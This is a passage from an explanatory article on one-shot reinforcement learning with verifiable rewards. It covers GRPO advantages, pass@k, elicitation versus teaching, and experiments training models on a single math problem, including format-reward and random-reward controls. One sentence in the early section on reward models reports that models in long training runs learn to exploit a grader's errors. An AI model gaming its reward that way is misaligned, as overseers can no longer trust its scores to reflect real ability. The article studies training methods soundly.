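# One-shot RLVR: what training on a single example shows about reasoning in language models

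## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a language model at tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. The model writes many answers, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes the right ones more likely. One-shot RLVR is the extreme case, in which the model trains on a single problem. It drew attention when *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on one problem raised a small model's mathematics scores about as much as training on 1,209 problems.

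Researchers disagree about what RLVR does to a model. Some hold that it brings out abilities the model learned earlier, others that it can teach the model new ones. A single problem contains almost no new mathematics, so a large gain from training on one favours the first view, provided that the model has actually improved at mathematics.

### From pretraining to rollouts

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the actual next token in an enormous body of text gets a higher probability. To generate text, the model samples a token according to its probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because sampling is random, the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly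 on the next, and RLVR depends on that variation.

The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights. According to Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, this family of models learned mathematics solely by completing text from a large corpus. So the base model has trained on a great deal of mathematics before it is rewarded for any correct answer, and it already solves some competition problems some of the time.

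In each RLVR training step, the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to a problem. A short program extracts the final answer from each rollout, usually from a box that the prompt asks for, and compares it with the known answer. Under an outcome reward, a rollout scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers also use a format reward as a control, which gives 1 whenever the program can extract a final answer, whether or not it is correct. The algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights, and the adjusted model writes new rollouts in the next step. Training uses no worked solutions, and the program doesn't check the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer through two cancelling mistakes still scores 1.

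Earlier reinforcement learning for language models mostly used a second neural network, called a reward model, to grade answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek dropped the reward model for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's errors. It trained the model directly from a pretrained base, using two fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and reasoning placed between designated tags. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

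AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It has 30 hard problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems. One MATH500 problem asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3).

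### The GRPO update

The algorithm must decide how strongly to reinforce each rollout. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the one that DeepSeek used and that Wang and colleagues adopted, compares each rollout with the others in its group, meaning the other answers to the same problem. A rollout with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes every token of the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The algorithm has no way to single out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

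If one rollout is correct in a group of eight, the size that Wang and colleagues used, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. With four right and four wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven right, the wrong rollout gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Fatemi and colleagues give the general rule that when c of N rollouts are correct, each correct one gets √((N − c)/c) and each wrong one gets −√(c/(N − c)). A rollout with the rarer outcome therefore carries more weight, whether it is a lucky success on a hard problem or a mistake on an easy one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of the method, since dividing by a small standard deviation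 inflates the advantages on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes no signal in that step. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO at both extremes. On eight problems from MATH, progress stalled once the model solved all of them every time. On four olympiad problems that the model could not solve, its answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because the only part of the training objective still active was a side term that penalized short answers less. A large training set usually hides this weakness, because some problems in each batch still have mixed results. With only one problem, the model has to get it right on some attempts and wrong on others, and one would expect learning to stop once it always gets the problem right.

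The advantages enter the first of three terms in the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

- The policy gradient loss makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far one batch can usefully move them.
- The KL loss penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, which helps to preserve its general command of language.
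- The entropy loss pushes the model towards more varied output by favouring a wider spread of probability over the next token.

Wang and colleagues weighted the KL loss at 0.001 and the entropy loss at −0.001, so both have much less weight than the policy gradient loss. Because the entropy weight is negative, training encourages higher entropy.

### Pass@k and crossing curves

The usual test score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers do not know p, so they estimate this chance by drawing a larger number n of answers and counting the c correct ones. They then compute the probability that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one: 1 − C(n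 − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
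| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The curves cross between six and seven attempts. The trained model is far better for someone who asks each question once, but its pass@1 scores don't show that it can no longer solve problem B. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports crossings like this on one benchmark after another. They are a main support for the view that RLVR adds nothing new.

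### Eliciting and teaching

Training elicits an ability when it makes a model reliably use an ability it already has, and teaches one when it gives the model an ability it lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a literature divided over which of these reinforcement learning does, with each side citing pass@k results in its favour. Accuracy alone cannot settle the question, because a rise from 30% to 60% may mean that the model solves new problems or that it solves the same ones more consistently (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026).

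An experiment can distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it if the prompt, the sampling method and the number of attempts (say, 256) are fixed in advance. If the base model produces at least one sound solution in those attempts and the trained model produces them most of the time, training has elicited the ability. If the base model produces none and the trained model regularly produces them, training has taught it.

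The definition has to include the number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of capability as solving some problem that the base model cannot solve at any sampling budget. This is too strict to be useful, because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of token sequences, including correct solutions. With unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any solution, so almost nothing would count as taught. Li and Liu (2026) make this argument in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, and propose asking what a model can produce in practice, within a finite budget. The answer then depends on the budget, so the same gain can count as teaching at 64 attempts and as eliciting at 1,024.

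There is a simple reason to expect elicitation from RLVR. Li and Liu show that when training maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible outcome gives each answer a probability proportional to

(old probability) × exp(reward / β)

Training of this kind only rescales the probabilities the model already assigned to its answers. With a strong penalty, β = 1, correct answers gain a factor of about 2.7 over wrong ones, which would raise a 2% success rate to about 5%. With β = 0.001, the factor is so large that the penalty barely constrains training. Sampling then becomes the tighter limit, because GRPO can reinforce a correct rollout only after the model has produced one. A group of eight rollouts contains a correct one about 15% of the time at a success rate of 2%, but almost never at a rate of one in a million.

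*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues instead that RLVR improves small steps on problems the model can already solve, and that the improved steps combine into long solutions that were previously out of reach. Suppose a solution takes 20 independent steps. If the base model gets each step right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes it about one time in eight. By the test above, training has taught the model to solve that problem, although it has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Whether this counts as eliciting or teaching depends on whether "ability" refers to a single step or the whole solution.

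Pass@k has other limits as a proxy for the distinction. It checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses count. A program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would get about 23% of AIME problems right within 256 attempts. Pass@k can also miss an ability the base model has, if the model works out the answer but writes it in a form the checker can't read. Small differences between models can also be noise. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, using no mathematics, then gave it and its base model 100 problems from MATH500, with 64 attempts at each. Each model solved 84, including three that the other did not, probably by chance. A few newly solved problems are therefore weak evidence that training taught the model something new.

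### How much data RLVR needs

By early 2025, open projects were applying reinforcement learning to sets of roughly 8,000 to 150,000 problems, but nobody had established how many they needed. In February, *LIMR* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math on 8,523 MATH problems and recorded how the model's reward on each problem changed over the run. It then trained a fresh copy on only the 1,389 problems whose reward curves were closest to the average curve. This copy averaged 58.1% on MATH500, AIME 2024 and another contest, AMC 2023, compared with 57.0% for the full set and 40.5% for the base model. Training on 1,389 randomly chosen problems gave only 49.4%, which suggests that the choice of problems matters as well as their number. The method saves no effort the first time, because selecting the problems requires a training run on the full set.

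Fatemi and colleagues went much further in April, in a study mainly about making models' answers shorter. They argued that a small training set need not lead to memorization, because the model keeps generating new answers to learn from. Training on four problems from MATH raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 33.5% to 63.1%. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7% to 9.2%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. Both teams used rewards that penalized a badly formatted answer more than a wrong one, so some of their gains may reflect better formatting.

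Wang and colleagues asked how far the training set for RLVR can be shrunk and still match the performance of the full set. Fatemi and colleagues did not show that four problems could do this.

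## The experiment with one training problem

Wang and colleagues drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition problems with answers, and looked for one that could replace the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on all 1,209 for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each problem at every pass through the data. Then they ranked the problems by the variance of that accuracy over the run, because GRPO learns from differences in reward. A problem ranks high if the model went from failing to solving it, and low if the model always or never solved it. They call the top-ranked problem π1, the next π2, and so on down to π1209.

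For a one-shot run, the researchers started again from the original base model and trained it on a single problem. Their software needed at least 128 problems per step, so they copied the problem 128 times. The model wrote eight rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 per step. A full run lasted 2,000 steps, so the model answered the same problem about two million times.

One-shot RLVR therefore saves data but no computation. Each step takes 1,024 rollouts whether the model trains on one problem or the full pool, and the ranking first requires a training run on the full pool. Wang and colleagues present their result as an observation about RLVR and don't recommend it as a way to train with less computation.

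### The wind problem

The top-ranked problem is an algebra exercise about a sail. The pressure P of the wind varies jointly as the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V, so P = kAV³ for some constant k. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. The task is to find the wind's velocity when the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

4 = k × 2 × 8³ = 1024k, so k = 1/256

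32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³, so V³ = 2048 and V ≈ 12.7

The answer in the dataset is 12.8, which is slightly wrong, so the model earns no reward for the more accurate 12.7. (Training with the corrected label gave similar test scores.)

The base model can already do almost all of this. It usually reaches V³ = 2048 and then gives varying values for the cube root. In 128 attempts before training, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8, the rewarded answer. To earn the reward every time, the model mostly had to change 12.7 to 12.8. At a rate of 6.3%, about 40% of groups of eight contain at least one rewarded answer, so GRPO can start reinforcing that answer from the first step.

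### Main results

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on six benchmarks: MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench (675 olympiad problems) and Minerva Math (272 undergraduate science problems).

| Training set | Problems | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 36.0 | 6.7 | 17.6 |
| Wind problem (π1) | 1 | 72.8 | 15.4 | 35.0 |
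| π13 | 1 | 73.6 | 16.7 | 35.7 |
| π1 and π13 | 2 | 74.8 | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| Full pool | 1,209 | 73.6 | 17.1 | 35.9 |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | 74.4 | 20.0 | 36.7 |

The best single problem, π13, is a geometry question about a line that cuts a circle. The base model solved it in 21.9% of attempts. Training on it alone doubled the average score and came within 0.2 points of the score from training on the full pool. Much of that gain may not come from better mathematics, since rewarding format alone raised the average to 28.7.

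Two measurement details make the gains over the base model look larger than they are. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same six benchmarks, so each trained score comes from the best of up to 100 versions. The saved versions were also stored at a higher numerical precision than the downloaded base model, and saving the untrained model in the same way raised its average from 17.6 to 19.6. Neither detail much affects the comparison between training on one problem and training on 1,209, because both runs were saved and selected in the same way.

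### Choosing the problem

Wang and colleagues trained separately on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Twelve of them raised the MATH500 score to between 64.0 and 74.4. The other two produced hardly any rewarded rollouts, because the dataset has a wrong answer for π1207 (4/5 instead of 2/3) and π1208 is so hard that the model almost never solved it. They reached only 54.0 and 45.0, which is still above the base model's score, perhaps because the entropy loss can improve formatting by itself.

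The ranking was a poor guide to which problems would work. π7 and π11, both near the top of the list, tied for the lowest score of the twelve at 64.0, while the last problem, π1209, reached 72.2. The ranking was somewhat more useful on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where training on the top 16 problems gave an average of 42.5 over the six benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for 16 random ones.

The subject of the training problem did not predict where the model would improve either. Training on π11, a number theory problem, raised the model's number theory score from 24.2 to 66.1, but training on π13, a geometry problem, raised it to 83.9. Training on π13 also raised the algebra score from 37.1 to 89.5. If the model were learning the content of its training problem, we would expect the largest gains in that problem's subject.

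The choice of problem still affects the result. The base model tends to get only the cube root step of the wind problem wrong, so Wang and colleagues trained on that step alone, with the prompt "Calculate ∛2048". The six-benchmark average reached 30.0, five points below training on the full wind problem and only 1.3 above training with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem allows more varied lines of reasoning. The result fits that explanation, but it is a single comparison.

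Ranking by variance also needs correct answers for the whole pool. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposed SHIFT, a method that needs neither answers nor a training run. The model answers each candidate problem once. SHIFT then measures how much the model's hidden state (the numbers that represent its internal processing at a given token) changes between the start and the end of the reasoning. The larger the change, the more useful the problem should be.

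To check this, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on ten problems, one at a time. The model's starting score was 40.0. Training on one of the five problems with the largest shifts raised it by 12.6 to 17.7 points, compared with 2.3 to 12.0 points for the five with the smallest. The rank correlation between shift and gain was 0.818, though testing only the two extremes probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is across the whole pool. Their main experiments used seven or 14 problems. Training on seven problems chosen by SHIFT gave a score of 62.7% on 150 held-out MATH500 problems, compared with 53.7% for seven random problems and 66.0% for the full pool of 350.

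Other work suggests that a small set can easily fall short. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model on sets of 8, 16, 128, 256 and 1,209 problems. Sixteen problems were enough to match the full set, but eight were not. If one good problem can be enough, eight should be too, so the difference probably comes from which problems were in the set or from details of the training.

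### Improvement after the training problem is solved

The model's accuracy on π1 and π13 levelled off near 100% before step 100. Its test scores kept rising for well over 1,000 steps, which Wang and colleagues call post-saturation generalization. In the run on the wind problem, the six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between step 100 and step 1,540. About four-fifths of the total gain came in the first 100 steps.

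The run on π13 gained 9.9 points between step 500 and step 2,000. Wang and colleagues compare its curve to "double descent", in which test performance improves, gets worse and improves again, so some of those points were probably ones the model had lost earlier. In the run on the full pool, accuracy on the training problems had still not levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test scores barely improved after step 1,000.

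GRPO gets no signal from a group of eight correct rollouts, but the model never becomes perfectly reliable. Wang and colleagues put its training accuracy in this phase at a little over 99%. At 99.5%, the chance that all eight rollouts are correct is 0.995⁸, or about 96%, so about 4% of groups still contain an error, which is about five of the 128 groups in each step. Because GRPO gives more weight to the rarer outcome, these few errors have a large effect on the update.

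Meanwhile, the model's answers to the training problem became less coherent. At step 500, its solution to the wind problem was short and orderly. By step 1,300, it was longer and full of odd phrasing. At step 1,860, it mixed the correct equations with fragments of code and words from several languages, but still ended with the answer 12.8.

The model's answers to test problems stayed readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500 at that step. Wang and colleagues tracked its answers to one test problem during the run. The problem asks for the roots of (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³. The base model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. At step 500 the model found only x = 5. At steps 1,300 and 1,860 it found all three roots, 3, 5 and 7, by two different methods. The model also used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often in its test answers late in training.

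### Which part of the loss matters

Late improvement on test data resembles grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training data and only much later, often suddenly, does well on new data. Grokking depends heavily on regularization, especially weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. Wang and colleagues tested whether this was grokking by training on the wind problem with different parts of the loss switched on. For each row, they report the best score on each test separately.

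| Active terms | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Weight decay, KL | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Policy gradient | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL, entropy | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Policy gradient, entropy | 75.6 | 17.1 |

The policy gradient loss produces nearly all of the gain on its own. Weight decay adds nothing, which is good evidence that the gain is not due to grokking. The entropy loss adds about four points on MATH500, or 20 problems out of 500.

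Entropy matters most late in the run. Without the entropy loss, the six-benchmark average improved little after about step 150, roughly when the model had mastered the wind problem. Adding the entropy loss raised the final average by 2.3 points, and sampling the rollouts more randomly raised it by another 0.8. These gains fit the arithmetic above, since a model that varies its answers keeps making occasional mistakes. But too much entropy is harmful. Tripling the weight of the entropy loss lowered the MATH500 score from 74.8 to 73.6.

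None of this explains why correcting rare mistakes on a sail problem should help with other problems. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the training problem acts as "implicit regularization". The entropy loss pushes the model to try new ways of writing a solution, and the policy gradient loss penalizes those that make it fail the problem it has already learned. The training problem would then serve as a check on these variations. They leave a rigorous analysis to future work. The gibberish is a problem for this account, because the model can pass the check by writing almost anything that ends with 12.8.

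### Other models and training methods

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models. The last column below gives the gain from the wind problem as a share of the gain from the full pool.

| Model | Before training | Wind problem | 1,209 problems | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
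| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 58% |

Training on one problem nearly matches training on the full pool only for the two base models that specialize in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model the same size as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one problem falls seven points short, and reaching 21.0 takes 16 problems. For Llama, RLVR achieved little with any training set, and nearly every run began to deteriorate before step 200, so the 65% is a ratio of two small gains. The wind problem may also suit the other models less well, because Wang and colleagues chose it using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

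The result does not depend on GRPO. With PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, training on the wind problem gave an average of 33.8, and training on the full pool gave 35.4.

Newer models gain much less. *ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied one-shot RLVR to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which already scores 85.8% on MATH500. Training on a problem chosen to be at the edge of the model's ability raised its average on four benchmarks from 53.23 to 54.16, and training on a random problem raised it to 53.31. The 2-billion-weight version did not improve (40.12 before, 40.08 after). Both models had already been through post-training, which may have provided most of the improvement that one-shot RLVR gives a base model.

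Training on a single problem can also be effective in on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it token by token. Cui and colleagues cite One-Shot OPD (Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which training on one query recovered a large fraction of the gain from the full dataset.

### Gains outside mathematics

Wang and colleagues also tested their models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Training on π13 raised the score on the easier part from 48.0 to 55.8 and on the harder part from 30.2 to 33.4. Training on the full pool lowered both, to 42.2 and 29.9.

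In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to design a problem that would help in many subjects. They had several strong models write about 500 candidates that mixed physics, chemistry and biology, and picked the one that drew on the widest range of mathematical skills. The solver must work out how many photons of violet light it takes to break every hydrogen bond in a short piece of DNA. The listed answer, 2, is slightly wrong, as in the wind problem. With the constants given, two photons supply about 0.2% too little energy, so the strict answer is 3.

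They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, on 128 copies of the DNA problem for 140 steps, with 16 rollouts per copy. The trained model averaged 30.8 over eight subject areas. The same base model averaged 19.5 after training on about 8,000 MATH problems and 25.0 after training on the 1,389 that LIMR selected. Li and colleagues tested the wind problem in the same way, and it gave an average of 24.1. On a 14-billion-weight model, the DNA problem again gave the highest average, 38.6, but the wind problem (34.5) gave a lower average than the MATH set (35.8).

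The method worked poorly for mathematics on OctoThinker-8B, a Llama-based model with extra training on long reasoning. Training on the DNA problem raised the model's MATH500 score only from 8.6 to 14.0, while training on the MATH set raised it to 73.0.

Even on Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage of training on the DNA problem is almost entirely outside mathematics. The model trained on it scored 38.3 in mathematics and 54.2 in biology, while the model trained on the MATH set scored 37.2 and 31.4. Some of this advantage may not reflect scientific reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, the model trained on MATH scored 11.7% and the one trained on the DNA problem scored 21.3%. Scores that far below the 25% expected from random guessing suggest that the models often failed to give a readable choice, and that training on the DNA problem partly fixed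 this.

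## How much of the gain is formatting, prompting or memory

The checking program gives no credit to a model that never states a final answer, so a test score can rise because the model solves more problems or because it states a final answer more often. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the full pool with the format reward, which ignores whether an answer is correct. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0 to 65.0, and its six-benchmark average rose from 17.6 to 28.7.

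The table compares this run with one-shot training on π13, the best single problem.

| Test | Base model | Format reward | π13 | Gain from format | Further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 73.6 | 29.0 | 8.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 45.9 | 53.8 | 17.8 | 7.9 |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 29.9 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
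| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Average | 17.6 | 28.7 | 35.7 | 11.1 | 7.0 |

So 61% of the average gain comes without any reward for correct answers. The share is 77% on MATH500 but only about 15% on the two AIME tests, probably because stating an answer more often helps little when the answer is usually wrong. The rest of the gain varies much less, between five and nine points on every test.

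### What the format reward fixes

Most of the "formatting" problem is that the base model fails to finish its answers. About 40% of its MATH500 outputs end in repetition, like the repeated "Highlight" described earlier, compared with about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues also used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each output contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. This gave the base model a score of 35.8%, almost the same as the grading program's 36.0%, so the program missed few correct answers.

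In the run on the wind problem, the share of MATH500 outputs with a boxed answer rose from 60% to 97% in the first 60 steps, and the score reached 69.8. By step 1,860 the score had risen to 74.0, although slightly fewer outputs had a boxed answer, so better formatting cannot easily explain the last four points.

Wang and colleagues also trained on the wind problem with the format reward, which gives a closer comparison. Across the six benchmarks, the model trained with the outcome reward averaged 35.0 and the one trained with the format reward averaged 29.2. The two models boxed an answer about equally often (93% and 92% of the time), so rewarding the correct answer to one problem added about six points.

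Format accounts for just as much of the gain from training on all 1,209 problems (11.1 of 18.3 points). On the 7-billion-weight model, however, one problem looks like a weaker substitute for the full pool once the format gain is removed. That model's average rises from 22.4 to 34.3 with the format reward, 40.2 with the wind problem and 42.8 with the full pool. The wind problem's total gain is 87% as large as the full pool's, but its gain beyond format is only 69% as large (5.9 points compared with 8.5).

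The control also weakens the finding that almost any problem works. Of the twelve problems that raised the MATH500 score to at least 64.0, four did no better than the format reward's best score of 65.6.

Gains outside mathematics need a similar check. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied four released pairs of 7-billion-weight models, each a base model and a version trained with ordinary RLVR. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the trained models gained an average of 22.5 points when scored with answer-reading programs from public code. The gain fell to 4.0 points with a program that also accepts answers stated in plain text, because the base models had often given the same answer as the trained models but outside the answer box. Wang and colleagues give no format-reward result for ARC, so the gains of 7.8 and 3.2 points from training on π13 may also come partly from formatting.

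### A solved example in the prompt

If the model mainly needs to be shown how to set out an answer, an example in the prompt might work as well as training. Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a solution the model had generated in the prompt before each test question. This raised the 7-billion-weight model's average score from 22.4 to 37.4, which is 84% of the gain from training on the wind problem and more than the gain from the format reward. The prompted model scored higher than the trained one on three of the six tests.

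The smaller model gained less, rising from 17.6 to 25.5, whereas training raised it to 35.0. Not every solved example helps. The four that Qwen's developers supply for use in prompts left the averages almost unchanged, at 18.0 for the smaller model and 21.7 for the larger one.

In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Wang and colleagues report that putting π13 in the prompt as an example gives worse results than using no example at all. With Qwen2.5-Math-72B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the wind problem does slightly worse as a prompt example than Qwen's own four examples. Since π13 is the best single problem for training, one-shot RLVR must do something other than reproduce the effect of a good example in the prompt. But the 7-billion-weight result shows how much better an untrained model can do with a different prompt. Even a prompt that looks useless can help. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious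 Prompts*, a post by another group, describes a "spurious prompt" that raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default.

### Training towards wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also changed the answer that earned the reward but kept the wind problem the same. The scores below are each run's best on each test.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's answer, 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
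| More accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| Wrong answer the model can learn, 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| Wrong answer the model never guesses, 929725 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Entropy loss only | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Format reward, full pool | 65.6 | 10.0 |

No rollout earns a reward when the target is 929725, so GRPO gets no signal and only the entropy loss and the minor terms are active. The model scores about the same as it does when trained with the entropy loss alone. That score is close to the one from training with the format reward, perhaps because more varied output breaks the repetition. Entropy-only training scored best after 20 steps, and the score later fell to zero as the output became random.

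The model learned to answer 4, and it scored lower than when it learned nothing from the reward. It still beat the base model by 21 points, presumably because a rollout had to state an answer to be rewarded. Training on the same problem with 12.8 as the rewarded answer gave a score 17.8 points higher. Part of that gap is harm from rewarding bad reasoning. The unguessable label does no such harm, and the 12.8 label still scored 10.4 points higher than it did. This is good evidence that the content of the reward matters, at least for this model.

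For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, ten steps of training with only the entropy loss raised the average to 19.5, slightly above the 19.0 from training on the wind problem. Llama's small one-shot gain is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything from the correct answer.

Training on a large pool can still work when many of the labels are wrong. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers in the pool, the small Qwen model still averaged 34.6. With 90% corrupted, about 120 problems still had correct answers, but the model averaged 31.2, below the 35.0 it reached after training on the wind problem alone.

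### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed correctness from the reward altogether by assigning rewards at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, and included one-shot RLVR for comparison. Yiping Wang, the lead author of the one-shot paper, was also a co-author of this one. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH500:

| Reward | Gain in points |
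|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| One-shot RLVR | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format | 13.8 |

The one-shot and format results roughly reproduce those of Wang and colleagues, who found gains of 28.2 and 14.8 points on the same model and test. But the random reward beat the format reward by 7.6 points, so training without correct answers can achieve more than the format reward shows, and subtracting the format gain may not remove all of that effect. One-shot RLVR beat the random reward by only 4.6 points on this model. Wang and colleagues ran no random-reward control on the 1.5-billion-weight model, where a wrong label hurt performance much more.

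Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far one batch can move the model. Suppose clipping starts once a token's probability has changed by more than 20%. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel on average within that range. Beyond it, clipping removes any push that would move the probability further away, leaving only those that bring it back.

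*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and training can correct it in both directions. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so training can only correct it upward. Over many updates, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

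For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is code reasoning, in which the model writes a program as part of its solution but cannot run it. Shao and colleagues found it in 65% of answers before training and over 90% after training with spurious rewards. The one-shot model also did this. At step 1,300, its solution to the cubic equation described earlier includes a check in Python, followed by an "output" that the model made up but that was correct.

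The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, a fully open model family, which suggests that the gains depend on habits particular to Qwen. Later work complicates this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens and assigned the rewards by coin toss, but the prompt still asked the model to solve a problem, show its reasoning and end with a number in a set format. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% for one OLMo 2 checkpoint, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Training on the random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. A large gain therefore doesn't require a training problem, as long as the prompt gets the model to respond as if it had one.

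Even training with correct rewards does not always raise test scores. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), an OLMo model learned its training problems about as well as Qwen and Llama models did, but its test scores fluctuated without rising.

### Memorized test problems

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves open three explanations for the random-reward gains. One is clipping. Another is that some models are strong enough to improve under almost any reward. The third is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's earlier training data.

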